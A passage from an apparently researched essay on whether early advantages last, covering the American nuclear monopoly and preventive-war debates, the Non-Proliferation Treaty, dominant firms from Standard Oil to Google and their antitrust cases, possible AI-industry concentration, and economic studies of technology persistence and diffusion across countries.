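A few people argued that the United States should use the monopoly before it disappeared. Groves wrote in January 1946 that a "ruthlessly realistic" country would destroy any unfriendly state's capacity to make atomic weapons before that state became a threat. Winston Churchill, then in opposition, suggested privately in 1948 that the West should tell the Soviets to leave Berlin and eastern Germany or see their cities razed.

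The best-known advocate was the philosopher Bertrand Russell, who later became a leading campaigner for nuclear disarmament. From 1945 he argued that only a world authority with a monopoly of atomic weapons could prevent an eventual nuclear war. He said the United States should press the Soviet Union to accept such an authority, and should be prepared to fight if it refused. He reasoned that a war while only one side had the bomb would be terrible, but much less so than a later war in which both had it.

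People still dispute what Russell recommended. After he spoke at Westminster School in London in November 1948, newspapers reported that he had called for an immediate attack. He denied this, saying he had urged the democracies to be ready for war in the hope that their firmness would prevent it. In the 1950s he denied ever having supported preventive war, but in a 1959 BBC interview he said the charge was "entirely true" and that he did not repent of it. Defenders such as the philosopher Ray Perkins say Russell favoured a conditional threat, which he expected to succeed without a war. One piece of evidence against this milder reading is a private letter of May 1948, in which Russell expected a war to devastate western Europe but thought it would still be worth fighting. The two readings differ less than they seem to, because a conditional threat works only if the person making it is prepared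 to carry it out.

Russell's argument depended on a later nuclear war being likely. None has happened, although several crises came close enough that this may be partly luck.

American war plans gave a more practical reason for refusing. Planners in 1946 estimated that the Soviet Union and its satellites had 197 divisions, against 17 for the United States and its allies, and expected them to overrun most of continental Europe. By early 1949 the plan was to drop 133 atomic bombs on 70 Soviet cities. That spring, a committee of officers under General Hubert Harmon concluded that the attack would kill about 2.7 million people and cut Soviet industrial capacity by 30 to 40%, but would not by itself force a surrender or stop the Soviet army from advancing. The United States also had too little intelligence about the Soviet Union to find and destroy its bomb programme. Some writers think AI could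 give a future leader the intelligence needed to find and destroy a rival's programme.

The years just after the monopoly help show whether the United States lacked the means or the will to press its nuclear advantage. In 1950 it had 299 bombs, while the Soviet Union had only a handful and no reliable way to deliver them to American cities. By 1952 the American lead was much larger. Yet Truman publicly rejected preventive war in 1950, and Eisenhower's government considered it and ruled it out in 1954. American troops also fought China, which had no bomb, to a stalemate in Korea. Officials still feared for western Europe, so American means remained limited. But they also thought that an unprovoked attack would be wrong and that the American public would not support it. Lack of means is probably enough to explain why the United States did not press its advantage before 1949, but lack of will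 explains more after that.

### The Berlin blockade

The Soviet Union challenged the United States directly while the monopoly lasted. In June 1948 it cut road, rail and barge traffic to the western sectors of Berlin, which lay deep inside the Soviet zone of Germany. Truman refused to give up the city but thought an armed convoy was too risky, so he chose to supply it by air.

In July the United States also sent B-29 bombers to Britain. The press presented them as an atomic force, and they were the same type of aircraft that had bombed Hiroshima, but none of them could carry an atomic bomb. The Air Force asked Truman for custody of the weapons. He declined, saying "I don't propose to have some dashing lieutenant colonel decide" when to drop one. That September he told his defense secretary that he would use the bomb if he had to, but prayed that he never would.

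American and British aircraft delivered about 2.5 million tons of supplies to West Berlin in some 275,000 flights, and the Soviets lifted the blockade in May 1949. The first bombers that could carry atomic weapons arrived in Britain two months later.

The monopoly did not deter Stalin from starting the Berlin blockade. It may have deterred him from shooting down the transport planes, which could have started a war, but the airlift is enough to explain why he gave up. The nuclear threat was so vague that it's hard to say whether it failed. The United States never told Stalin to reopen the roads or face an atomic attack. Early in the crisis, it would have needed weeks to carry out such an attack and could have used a few dozen bombs at most.

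### Whether nuclear superiority wins disputes

Political scientists have looked for patterns across many crises to learn how much nuclear superiority helps a state in a dispute, because a single crisis can't settle the question. In *Standoffs*, a chapter of their book on nuclear coercion, Sechser and Fuhrmann (2017) studied 210 episodes between 1918 and 2001 in which one state demanded a change from another and threatened force. They counted a threat as successful only if the target met every demand and the threatening state didn't have to use force.

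Challengers with nuclear weapons succeeded 20% of the time, compared with 32% for those without them. When only the challenger had nuclear weapons, it succeeded 16% of the time, compared with 33% in all other cases. Sechser and Fuhrmann then adjusted for other factors, such as conventional strength and what was at stake. The estimated chance of success was 29% with nuclear weapons and 41% without, a difference that could be due to chance. They therefore conclude that nuclear weapons don't help a state coerce others, but not that the weapons make it less able to do so. For example, the United States could not get North Korea to release the crew of a captured ship in 1968, or Iran to release American hostages in 1979.

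Their explanation is that nuclear weapons are of little use for most of what a coercer wants to do. They can't be used to rescue hostages, and they may destroy the territory in dispute. Using them would also turn much of the world against the attacker. Few demands are worth that, so the target doesn't believe the threat.

By contrast, Matthew Kroenig found in 2013 that the state with more nuclear weapons was more likely to win a crisis. He studied 52 pairings of nuclear-armed states in 20 crises. He argues that each side in a crisis raises the risk of war until one backs down, and that the state with the larger arsenal can tolerate more risk because it expects to suffer less if war comes.

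The two studies measure different things. Kroenig's data come from a general database of international crises, and Sechser and Fuhrmann report that about 85% of its crises involved no coercive threat. In 1964, for instance, American aircraft carried Belgian paratroopers to rescue hostages in the Congo. The database lists this as a victory for the United States and a defeat for the Soviet Union, though neither had threatened the other. Kroenig replied on the political science blog Duck of Minerva that the database was long established and widely accepted. Higgins, Huff and Strezhnev, in *Survivability Not Superiority*, reanalysed his data and found that having weapons able to survive an attack mattered more than having the larger arsenal. They warned that the sample was too small for firm conclusions.

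Sechser and Fuhrmann's success rates can also mislead because they don't measure how much each state demanded. Another post on Duck of Minerva gives the example of strong states that demand 90% of whatever is in dispute and weak states that demand 30%. If each group gets its way half the time, their success rates are equal, but the strong states gain three times as much. Sechser and Fuhrmann reply that nuclear states were less likely than others to make demands over territory or leadership (51% versus 72%), and that a model of which threats states choose to make gave similar results. This partly answers the objection, but the subject of a demand is only a rough guide to its size.

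Neither study provides much evidence about 1945–1949. Kroenig included only crises in which both sides had nuclear weapons, which excludes the American monopoly. Sechser and Fuhrmann's list of failed threats by nuclear states has no American entry before 1964. Their figures for cases in which only one side had nuclear weapons come mostly from later disputes with smaller countries.

In *Compelling with the Bomb*, Downes and Glaser (2024) argue that both camps have counted the wrong cases, because most threats by nuclear states do not involve nuclear weapons. They found only ten real nuclear threats since 1945 that aimed to make a target change its behavior, and judged about 30% of them successful. The successes were the American threat to Japan in 1945, the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, and Soviet pressure on China in 1969.

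Japan differs from the other two because its leaders did not know the bomb existed when they chose to keep fighting. Downes and Glaser expect a large nuclear advantage to matter most in this situation. A state that enters a dispute already knowing about its rival's weapons has usually decided that it can bear the risk. If they are right, the bomb's power to coerce was greatest in August 1945 and fell once every government knew about it, well before any other country had built one. The evidence is thin, though, because it comes from a single case, and the Soviet Union also declared war on Japan between the two bombings.

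### The privilege that lasted

The United States had more warheads than the Soviet Union for many years after 1949, and its stockpile peaked at 31,255 in 1967. But the Soviets matched each technical advance. Norris (2013), in *The History of the U.S. Nuclear Stockpile 1945-2013*, concludes that the United States could never sustain its superiority or take advantage of it. Britain tested a bomb in 1952, France in 1960 and China in 1964.

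The United States and the Soviet Union, though rivals, then found a common interest in keeping other countries from getting nuclear weapons. They led the drafting of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which opened for signature in 1968 and took effect in 1970. It recognises as nuclear-weapon states only the five countries that had exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967: the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China. All other members accept inspections and promise never to acquire nuclear weapons. In return they get help with civilian nuclear power and a promise that the five will negotiate towards disarmament, with no deadline. Members made the treaty permanent in 1995.

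As in Venice, the insiders let in a few newcomers and then changed the rules of entry. A country can no longer become a recognized nuclear-weapon state under the Non-Proliferation Treaty by building a bomb, because the cutoff date has passed, and any amendment needs the consent of all five such states. This arrangement has lasted more than fifty years, much longer than the four-year American monopoly.

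Nine states now have nuclear weapons: the five that the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognizes as nuclear powers, plus India, Pakistan and Israel, which never joined the treaty, and North Korea, which announced its withdrawal in 2003. President Kennedy feared in 1963 that 15 to 25 states might have them by the 1970s. The treaty is only part of the reason the number is so much lower. Many countries that could have built a bomb relied on American protection instead, and others found the cost too high.

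The privilege is also much narrower than the domination that Russell and Groves had in mind. It belongs to five states that are often hostile to one another, and it does not let them command other states. But the five can legally keep their nuclear weapons, while another treaty member that seems to be seeking them risks sanctions or attack, as Iran has found.

The treaty is under strain. In May 2026, its members failed for the third time in a row to agree on a final document at the review conference they hold about every five years. Arms Control Today's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026) reports that the United States insisted that the document criticise Iran's nuclear programme, while Iran refused and objected that the text no longer condemned American and Israeli attacks on its nuclear sites. Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further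 away* (2026) also blames the five nuclear powers for resisting serious disarmament talks. Kimball (2026), in *Cracks in the Foundation of the NPT*, finds that governments still express strong support for the treaty but do too little to carry it out. The failed conference did not change anyone's legal obligations, so the five keep their special status.

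## Early leaders in business, from Standard Oil to Google

There have been only a few overseas empires and one nuclear monopoly, but thousands of firms have been the first to sell something new. Researchers can therefore estimate how often an early lead lasts by counting the failures as well as the successes. Their first estimates were much too high because most of the failures were missing from the data.

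### Pioneers and survivors

In 1983 the trade magazine *Advertising Age* looked up the brands that had led 25 American product categories in 1923. Nineteen were still in first place, including Coca-Cola and Gillette. Academic studies also found that early entrants had an advantage. Most used PIMS, a database in which managers described their own businesses, and found that pioneers held about 29% of their markets, roughly twice the share of late entrants.

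Golder and Tellis (1993), in *Pioneer Advantage*, pointed out two faults in this evidence. The database was built from questionnaires, so it left out pioneers that had gone bankrupt. Managers also decided for themselves whether their business was a pioneer, and those at 52% of the businesses said it was, sometimes several in the same market. Over time, people come to assume that a successful firm was the first. One well-known study treated Miller Lite as the first light beer, although Trommer's Red Letter had gone on sale 14 years earlier.

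To avoid both faults, Golder and Tellis consulted books and magazines, many written when each product was new. They traced about 500 brands in 50 product categories and could identify the first seller in 36. They compared these pioneers with "early leaders", the firms that had the largest share when the market began to grow quickly.

| | Pioneers | Early leaders |
|---|---|---|
| Failed | 47% | 8% |
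| Average market share | 10% | 28% |
| Leading the market at the time of the study | 11% | 53% |

The early leaders entered, on average, 13 years after the pioneers. The pioneers' average market share is 10% if failed pioneers count as zero and 19% if they are excluded, so survivorship explains about half the gap between this study and the older ones. In categories that began after the Second World War, the typical pioneer led for only five years. Pioneers of durable goods failed more than twice as often as pioneers of products like food and soap, which Golder and Tellis attribute to faster technical change.

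More than half of the 36 categories came from a list of long-lived leaders or contained a famous pioneer, which should have made pioneers look better than they are. The figures for early leaders need more caution, because a firm that already has the largest share of a growing market has succeeded where most entrants fail. Its later success doesn't show that entering 13 years late is a good plan. The study also measured market share, not profit, and some pioneers may have earned plenty before they left. But it refutes the idea that the first firm in a market usually keeps it. Being ahead when the market becomes large seems to matter much more than entering first.

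*Late Mover Advantage* (Shankar, Carpenter and Krishnamurthi, 1998) argues that late entrants can overtake a pioneer in two main ways. Some find a version of the product that customers prefer, as Nestlé did when its Taster's Choice passed Maxim, the first freeze-dried coffee. Others keep innovating, as Gillette did to pass Star, the first safety razor.

### How an early lead can last

In 1988 the management scholars Marvin Lieberman and David Montgomery reviewed the reasons why some early firms do stay ahead. They identified three mechanisms:

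- **Learning.** A firm's costs fall as it gains experience, and patents or secrecy can stop rivals from using what it has learned.
- **Scarce assets.** The first firm can take the best sites, or sign long contracts with the few available suppliers.
- **Switching costs.** Customers who change supplier may have to retrain their staff, replace equipment or give up something they have built.

An early leader's advantages have limits. A later firm can often copy the pioneer's knowledge for less than it cost to discover. New technology can make a scarce asset worthless, and an established firm may be slow to adopt that technology because it would compete with the firm's own products.

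Standard Oil, IBM, Microsoft and Google were picked because they won, as the famous conquests were, but they help show what kept dominant firms in place and what weakened them. None of the four pioneered the business that made it dominant.

### Standard Oil

Americans had been refining petroleum for more than a decade when John D. Rockefeller and his partners founded Standard Oil in 1870. The company began with about 10% of the country's refining capacity and had about 90% by 1879. It shipped so much oil that railways gave it secret discounts, and it used its cost advantage to buy out competitors, including 22 of the 26 other refineries in Cleveland in early 1872. It later built pipelines that its remaining rivals could not match. In the 1880s it concentrated production in a few very large refineries and cut the cost of a gallon of kerosene from about 1.5 cents to about half a cent.

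Standard Oil never controlled most potential oil fields. After a huge discovery at Spindletop, Texas, in 1901, new companies such as Gulf and Texaco grew quickly. Demand was also moving from kerosene for lamps to petrol for cars, which gave newcomers another opening. Standard's share of refining had fallen to about 64% by 1911, when the Supreme Court ordered the company to split into 34 companies.

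The court broke up Standard Oil, but its shareholders received stock in all of the successors, and that stock soon rose sharply in value. Rockefeller therefore kept his fortune even though he lost control of the industry. Two of the largest successors became Exxon and Mobil, which merged in 1999.

### IBM

IBM also entered the computer market late. Remington Rand sold the first commercial mainframe in 1951 and IBM followed in 1953, but IBM dominated the market by 1955, as Golder and Tellis note. The company already supplied many large organisations with punched-card machines and had the salespeople to reach them.

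In 1964 IBM announced System/360, a family of computers that could all run the same programs. Customers could move to a larger machine in the family without rewriting their software, but switching to another maker usually meant rewriting all of it. IBM held about 70% of the mainframe market for much of the next two decades.

The US government sued to break up IBM in 1969 and dropped the case in 1982, calling it "without merit". By then customers were moving to smaller, cheaper computers. IBM entered the personal computer market in 1981, six years after the first firm did, and quickly led it. But it had built its machine from parts that anyone could buy, with a processor from Intel and an operating system from Microsoft. Other companies were soon selling compatible copies. IBM lost about $8 billion in 1993 and later sold its personal computer business. It still dominates mainframes, though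 they are now a small part of computing.

The lawsuit may still have mattered. In 1969 IBM began to charge separately for software it had previously included with its computers, which helped independent software companies grow. Historians disagree about how much the threat of a breakup contributed to that decision.

### Microsoft

Microsoft bought the basis of its operating system from a small Seattle company for less than $100,000. Its contract with IBM let it sell the system to other computer makers, so every firm that copied IBM's machine became a customer for Microsoft.

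Microsoft's position then rested on a network effect, in which a product becomes more useful as more people use it. Software developers wrote for Windows because most users had it, and users chose Windows because most software ran on it. In 1999 a federal judge found that Windows had more than 95% of the market for operating systems on Intel-compatible computers, and that about 70,000 programs ran on it. Even a rival with a good operating system could not have persuaded developers to rewrite thousands of programs for a system that nobody used yet.

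In 2000, a judge ordered Microsoft to split in two. An appeals court cancelled the split the following year but agreed that Microsoft had broken the law to protect its monopoly. The settlement required Microsoft to share technical information with other software makers and barred it from punishing computer makers who promoted rival products. Some people believe these limits kept Microsoft from crushing Google while Google was small, which is plausible but hard to prove.

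Smartphones did more damage, because they gave developers a reason to write software for something other than Windows. By 2017 more people were using the web on Google's Android than on Windows, according to the traffic tracker StatCounter. But Microsoft had spent decades of Windows profits on other businesses, including the data centres that make it one of the three firms with most of the world's AI compute. Windows still runs most desktop computers, though that no longer gives Microsoft control of most computing.

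### Google

Google launched in 1998, several years after AltaVista and Yahoo, and succeeded because its results were better. When it went to trial over search, it handled almost 90% of American queries. That scale helps Google keep its lead, because it uses data on what people click to improve its results.

Google also paid for its position. In 2021 it gave Apple, phone makers and others $26.3 billion to make its search engine the default. Microsoft's Edge browser gives some idea of how much defaults matter. Microsoft's own search engine, Bing, is the default on Edge and handles about 80% of searches there, compared with about 6% across the whole market. Part of this difference must come from the kind of people who choose Edge, but it's probably too large for that to explain all of it.

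In August 2024 Judge Amit Mehta ruled that Google had illegally maintained its monopoly. The Justice Department wanted Google to sell Chrome, but in September 2025 Mehta refused to order the sale. Winston & Strawn's *Antitrust Remedies in United States v. Google* (2025) dates the final judgment to that December and describes a six-year programme to open up the market. Google can no longer make exclusive deals and has to share some search data with competitors, but it can still pay to be the default search engine.

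Both sides have appealed. Google wants the whole ruling thrown out and argues that AI companies such as OpenAI should get none of its data (MacRumors, *Google Appeals Antitrust Ruling, Says Apple Chose Its Search Engine*, 2026). Writing for Google in *Why we’re appealing the DOJ Search distribution case*, Mulholland (2026) says people use its search engine "because they want to". The states that joined the lawsuit want Google banned from paying to be the default search engine. Otherwise, they told the court, Google will be "free to buy tomorrow's defaults with the fruits of yesterday's anticompetitive conduct" (quoted in Law360, *States Ask DC Circ. To Ban Google From Paying To Be Default*). In October 2026 both sides jointly asked for a hearing as early as 9 December (Law360, *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal*).

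A second case concerns the technology that sells advertising space on websites. Judge Leonie Brinkema ruled in 2025 that Google had an illegal monopoly there as well, because it tied its exchange, where advertisers bid for space, to the software that websites use to offer it. The government asked her to make Google sell the exchange. She declined on 2 September 2026, calling a sale "neither realistic nor needed" (quoted in TechSpot's *A judge ruled Google broke antitrust law*). Google must instead let competing exchanges connect to its software on the same terms as its own.

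The Department of Justice (2026) called this substantial relief. Montoya (2026), in *A Deep Dive into the Antitrust Remedies that Spared Google's Ad Tech*, is much less impressed, because the order lasts six years instead of the fifteen the government requested and exempts the tool big advertisers use. She also reports that Google had broken similar orders in other countries. Google has appealed this case too.

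Both judges gave the rise of AI as a reason for restraint. Smartphones had weakened Microsoft more than any court did, so it was reasonable to expect a new technology to do the same to Google. Montoya thinks Google is instead using AI to strengthen its hold on search. Investors seem optimistic about the company. Alphabet, which owns Google, gained $1.3 trillion in value in the year after Mehta's decision, according to ABC News' *Judge orders changes to Google's digital ads business* (2026). That figure covers all of Alphabet's businesses, though, and may reflect hopes for its AI models more than confidence in its search monopoly.

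### What the courts have done

In 1984 the US government broke up AT&T, which had controlled most American telephone service for decades. A settlement split its local networks from its long-distance business. Long-distance prices then fell as competitors grew. American authorities have not broken up another dominant technology company since. They have lost all three of their recent attempts, Law360's *Keeping Google Ad Tech Biz Intact 'Not A Close Call'* reports, with trials of Amazon and Apple still to come. The third loss was a case against Meta, the owner of Facebook. The judge decided that Meta no longer had a monopoly, mainly because so many people had moved to TikTok.

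Courts are also slow. The case against IBM took 13 years, and the search case against Google, filed in 2020, was still under appeal six years later. Baer and Wheeler (2026) argue in *Too little, too late* that enforcement after the fact cannot keep pace with technology markets. Standard Oil had lost about a quarter of the market before its breakup, and IBM lost its hold on computing without being broken up. Both lost ground mainly to new entrants and new technology. Litigation may have helped those entrants by making the leaders more cautious, but that effect is hard to measure.

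### Firms come and go, but industries have become more concentrated

A market can stay concentrated even as its leading firms change. The leading firms in computing have included IBM, Microsoft and Google, and the industry was highly concentrated throughout.

*100 Years of Rising Corporate Concentration* (2024), by Spencer Kwon, Yueran Ma and Kaspar Zimmermann, uses American tax statistics to track the share of corporate assets held by the largest companies. The largest 1% of corporations held about 70% of all corporate assets in the early 1930s and about 97% by the 2010s. The share held by the largest 0.1% rose from about 47% to 88%. Concentration rose first in manufacturing and mining, then after the 1970s in services, retail and wholesale. It rose most in the industries that spent more on research and information technology, and those industries also grew faster. Kwon and colleagues therefore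 think growing economies of scale are a likelier explanation than weak competition policy.

These numbers do not show that the same firms stayed on top. The largest 0.1% also includes thousands of companies in different businesses, so this is far from control by a small group. Lanier Benkard, Ali Yurukoglu and Anthony Lee Zhang found in *Concentration in Product Markets* (2021) that concentration fell between 1994 and 2019 in markets defined narrowly as products a buyer would choose between. It rose only when they grouped those markets into broad sectors. They suggest that big, efficient firms have been entering one another's markets, so a few firms can own more of the economy while each faces more competition for any one product.

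The economist James Bessen and several colleagues measured how often the top firms in each American industry lost their rank. The rate rose for about three decades after 1970, then fell sharply after 2000, to roughly half its peak. The decline was largest where leading firms had spent heavily on their own software. Walmart's system for managing stock is a typical example, because a smaller shop cannot buy an equivalent. This is a form of the learning advantage that Lieberman and Montgomery described, but the knowledge is inside systems that took years and billions of dollars to build, and it spreads more slowly than the design of a machine.

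### Does market power fade by itself?

In Project Syndicate's *Market Power Is Permanent, and Technological Competition Does Not Remove It*, the Stanford economist Mordecai Kurz argues that private ownership of technology, backed by patents and trade secrets, lets market power build up quickly during a wave of innovation, as it did after the 1980s. He says a firm can then keep that power by improving its technology before anyone catches up and by buying the start-ups that might have replaced it. Most economists have instead accepted some monopoly power as a temporary reward for innovation, which ends as patents expire, secrets leak and competitors catch up. Kurz's 2023 book, *The Market Power of Technology*, attributes the decline of market power in the middle of the twentieth century to deliberate policy, including antitrust enforcement and high taxes.

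Moggi (2026) applies similar reasoning to AI in *The AI Regime*. Developers improve their models mainly by using more chips and data, so the cost of entry keeps rising and the firms that invested early learn the most. On this account, concentration results from how the technology advances and will probably last.

Kurz shows that market power persists in general, but a particular firm can still lose it. IBM kept improving its mainframes and Microsoft kept improving Windows, and neither could stop customers from moving to a different kind of device. Kurz may also overstate market power. He infers it from the gap between what investors pay for companies and the value of the capital those companies own, and part of that gap may be software, training and data that accountants record badly.

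Bessen's findings weaken the first reply because they suggest that replacement has become rarer, but they don't show that a leader's position is permanent. A firm that is half as likely to lose its place each year will keep it about twice as long on average, which for most industries still means years or decades. Kurz has a stronger case when he says that nobody should count on competition to remove a leader by any particular date.

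### What happens after a bust

Technology booms often end in a crash. In *How an AI bust can make Big AI bigger*, Tom Wheeler (2026), a former chairman of the US Federal Communications Commission, argues from the history of the railways that a crash could increase the leaders' advantage. He warns that the dominant AI firms could absorb their failing rivals unless regulators act first.

American railway building boomed and collapsed three times between 1869 and 1896. At its height in the early 1870s it cost $400 million a year, nearly 5% of the economy, according to Fortune (2026). Investors had paid for far more track than the traffic required, and many lines could not repay their debts after the panic of 1873. Financiers such as J. P. Morgan reorganised and combined the bankrupt companies. By the early 1900s seven financial groups controlled two-thirds of the country's track, according to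 Princeton CITP's *Why the GenAI Infrastructure Boom May Break Historical Patterns*. Britain had a similar boom earlier. Parliament authorised more than nine thousand miles of railway between 1844 and 1847, the bubble burst, and a few large regional monopolies emerged, according to *Big Tech is Like Standard Oil* (2026).

A bust favours companies that still have cash, which need not be the first or those with the best technology. Jay Cooke, the most famous American banker of his day, was financing a railway to the Pacific when his bank failed and set off the Panic of 1873. In AI, Microsoft, Alphabet, Meta and Amazon have paid for much of their building out of profits, while Fortune notes that OpenAI and Anthropic have had to rely on investors. A crash could therefore shift control of AI from the companies with the best models to those with the largest other businesses.

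Other busts have helped newcomers. Telephone companies laid far too much optical fibre in the late 1990s, and after they went bankrupt the cheap capacity helped internet start-ups to grow. According to the Princeton article, an AI crash would probably not spread its benefits so widely, though open-weight models could be a useful leftover. *After the AI Crash* (2026) proposes that Congress turn abandoned data centres into a public cloud service. AI chips become obsolete within a few years, whereas railway track lasts for decades, so a survivor that bought its rivals' equipment cheaply would soon have to replace most of it. The buildings and their power connections would keep their value longer.

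The American railway groups kept most of their power until 1906, when Congress let a federal commission set maximum rates. From the 1920s, lorries and cars took much of their traffic.

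## What large samples of countries and technologies show

Most of the cases so far, apart from the surveys of business pioneers, are famous because somebody won. Economists have tried to avoid this selection bias by collecting data on every country and technology they can find records for.

### Technology in 1500 and income today

Comin, Easterly and Gong (2010), in *Was the Wealth of Nations Determined in 1000 BC?*, asked whether places that were ahead long ago are still ahead. They scored the territory of each of more than 100 modern countries from 0 to 1 for the technologies its inhabitants used in 1000 BC, AD 0 and 1500, before European colonisation. Korea in 1000 BC, for example, had farming, pottery, metalwork, pack animals and bronze, but no wheeled vehicles, iron or writing, and scored 0.6.

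Places that were ahead at the two earlier dates were usually still ahead in 1500 (the correlation was 0.69 for both dates). Their scores at those dates did not reliably predict income in 2002, but their technology in 1500 did, accounting for 18% of the variation in income between countries.

Even so, the leaders changed. In 1000 BC the Middle East scored 0.95, China 0.90 and western Europe 0.65. By 1500 western Europe scored 0.94, China 0.88 and the Middle East 0.70. *Another, Simpler Look*, a reply to this research, compared the wealth and complexity of up to eleven regions over as much as ten thousand years and found that their ranking was stable only for limited periods.

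Comin and colleagues describe how an early lead might last with an equation. Leaving out random noise, it is

$$A_t - A_{t-1} = A_{t-1}^{\gamma}\,e^{\theta}$$

Here $A$ is a country's level of technology in a given generation, $\gamma$ is how much existing technology helps it adopt more, and $\theta$ covers everything else that affects adoption. If $\gamma$ is below 1, countries that are behind grow proportionally faster, and early leads eventually disappear. If $\gamma$ equals 1, a lead keeps its relative size. If $\gamma$ is above 1, the leader pulls away, but growth soon becomes implausibly fast, so this case cannot be a complete explanation.

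A lead could also last because $\theta$ stays higher in some countries, perhaps thanks to better government. To separate these explanations, Comin and colleagues compared sectors within the same country. They found that sectors that were unusually advanced in 1500 tended to be so today. Good government across the whole country would not explain this pattern, so they took it as evidence that old technology makes new technology cheaper to adopt.

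The scores are crude because they record whether anyone used a technology but not how widely, and each country gets the score of the most advanced culture within its modern borders.

### Rich colonies that became poor

In *Reversal of Fortune*, Acemoglu, Johnson and Robinson (2002) found the opposite pattern among former European colonies. Those that were relatively rich in 1500 are now relatively poor. Nobody recorded national incomes in 1500, so the paper used urbanisation and population density as signs of prosperity. Among the 41 countries with data on towns, a colony that was ten percentage points less urban in 1500 has roughly twice the income per head today. The lands of the Aztecs, Incas and Mughals were richer than North America or Australia in 1500 and are much poorer now.

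Acemoglu and colleagues attribute the reversal to the different institutions Europeans set up in their colonies. In rich, crowded colonies, Europeans took over existing systems of tribute and labour, as Spain did in Mexico and Peru. In poor, thinly populated ones, they settled in large numbers and created institutions that encouraged investment. In a 2001 version of the paper, Acemoglu and colleagues date the reversal to the nineteenth century, when the settler colonies were better able to take advantage of industry.

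The sample is small and the measures of prosperity are indirect. In *How Nations Succeed*, Kvangraven and Constantine also object that the explanation is too simple and linear.

Persistence and reversal can both be true because people moved and took technology and institutions with them. The territory of the United States scored very low for technology in 1500, but most Americans today descend from people who lived elsewhere at the time. Comin and colleagues therefore recalculated each country's score based on where the ancestors of its current population lived in 1500. With this change, technology in 1500 accounted for 50% of the variation in income, up from 18%.

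This does not show that ancestry makes countries rich. Settlers brought tools, laws and trading connections, and they took land from people weakened by epidemics, so it is hard to separate these effects. National averages also do not show who benefited. The United States became rich, but the peoples who held its territory in 1500 lost nearly all of it.

### Why a hundred countries may be only a few cases

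The economist Morgan Kelly argues that many findings of persistence look much more certain than they are because neighbouring places tend to resemble one another. For example, incomes today and heresy trials in the Middle Ages both vary gradually across the map, so a rich region will often overlap by chance with one that had many trials, or few. A standard statistical test then counts every town in the region as separate evidence of a link.

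In *The Standard Errors of Persistence* (2019), Kelly simulated unrelated random patterns at 200 places and compared them. When places resembled others up to about a third of the map's width away, nearly half of the comparisons passed a statistical test that unrelated patterns should pass only one time in twenty. Kelly then checked 27 published studies and found only about a quarter of the results robust. In *Understanding Persistence* (2020), Kelly added basic controls for regional trends to 25 studies, and the estimated effects typically fell by more than half.

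In a later paper, also called *The Standard Errors of Persistence*, Conley and Kelly (2024) retested one leading result from each of 30 studies. They removed broad geographical trends and allowed for similarity between neighbours. Only two results remained significant at the usual 5% level, one about the Spanish Inquisition and one about folklore.

Comin and colleagues' result on old technology and the result on the reversal both failed the test. With the original methods, the probability of finding so strong a link by chance was about 0.2% for each. In the test, it rose to 23% for old technology and 80% for the reversal.

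This test can easily miss a real effect because it usually divides the data into only four or five large blocks, so failing it does not prove that an effect is absent. Conley and Kelly conclude that the influence of the distant past could be overwhelming or trivial, and that we can't determine which from the available data.

Western Europe did overtake the Middle East, and the United States and Australia did go from little technology to great wealth, but the evidence for a general rule is much weaker. Much of the link between past technology and modern income comes from differences between continents, and there are very few continents. A sample of a hundred countries may therefore contain only a handful of independent histories, including the same European conquests that produced the famous cases.

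### Technologies arrive sooner, but use remains unequal

Kelly's criticism applies less to studies of modern technologies, because they track how each technology spread instead of using the distant past to predict the present. Comin and Hobijn (2010), in *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion*, studied 15 technologies in 166 countries over two centuries. On average, countries adopted a technology 45 years after its invention, and they adopted newer technologies faster than older ones. This lag includes any delay in the leading countries, so the lag between leader and follower is usually shorter.

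Records often begin after a technology has arrived, so Comin and Hobijn inferred the arrival date from the shape of its later growth. Use of a new technology tends to rise steeply at first and then more slowly. If growth in one country is still slowing sharply when it has become steady elsewhere, the technology probably reached that country later. In a 2008 draft, they obtained precise and plausible dates for only about two-thirds of the 1,278 combinations of country and technology. They estimated that differences in arrival time account for at least a quarter of the differences in income per head between countries.

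Early arrival doesn't guarantee wide use. *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?* (Comin and Mestieri, 2017) extended the method to 25 technologies in 139 countries and separated when a technology arrived from how intensively a country eventually used it. Over two centuries, poor countries came closer to rich ones in how soon they adopted new technologies, but fell further behind in how intensively they used them. On average, non-Western countries used a technology about half as intensively as Western ones.

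Incomes can diverge even as technology arrives sooner. Suppose a worker produces 1 unit a day by hand and 10 with a machine. An old machine reaches the follower country 50 years after the leader, and a newer, equally productive one arrives after only 5. The table shows what happens once the level of use has stabilized in both countries.

| | Old machine | New machine |
|---|---|---|
| Follower's delay | 50 years | 5 years |
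| Leader's workers using it | 80% | 80% |
| Follower's workers using it | 60% | 20% |
| Leader's output per worker | 8.2 | 8.2 |
| Follower's output per worker | 6.4 | 2.8 |
| Leader's output relative to follower's | 1.3 times | 2.9 times |

The delay has fallen by 90%, but the gap in output has more than doubled because so few of the follower's workers have the new machine.

Average income in Western countries was 1.9 times that of other countries in 1820 and 7.2 times in 2000. Comin and Mestieri estimate that the spread of technology explains about three-quarters of this widening. Differences in when technologies arrived mattered most in the nineteenth century, and differences in how intensively countries used them mattered most in the twentieth. The twentieth-century finding fits Jeffrey Ding's emphasis on how widely a country uses a technology.

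Comin and Mestieri do not try to explain why intensity of use diverged. They infer intensity from a model that adjusts for income and general trends, so a mistake in the model could look like a difference in use. Their "Western" group contains 17 countries, including Japan, many of which fought one another during the period. A wider gap between this group and everyone else did not give any one member lasting control.

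The gap between countries in their use of a particular technology can still shrink. Comin, Hobijn and Rovito, in *Five Facts You Need to Know About Technology Diffusion*, found that countries' use of a typical technology converged by about 4% a year, and three times faster for technologies developed since 1925 than for earlier ones. This is compatible with Comin and Mestieri's result, because countries that start very far apart can move closer together and still end up far apart, and new technologies keep opening new gaps.

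*How Do New Technologies Diffuse?* (Fink, Menéndez and Raffo, World Intellectual Property Organization, 2026) is a more recent update. It covers 31 technologies in 139 countries and finds an average lag of 41 years. Developing economies use technologies about 53% as intensively as advanced ones. This gap widened for successive technologies invented before 1990, but narrowed for the three generations of mobile network introduced since then. Developing economies used 4G more intensively than advanced ones, at 135% of the advanced level.

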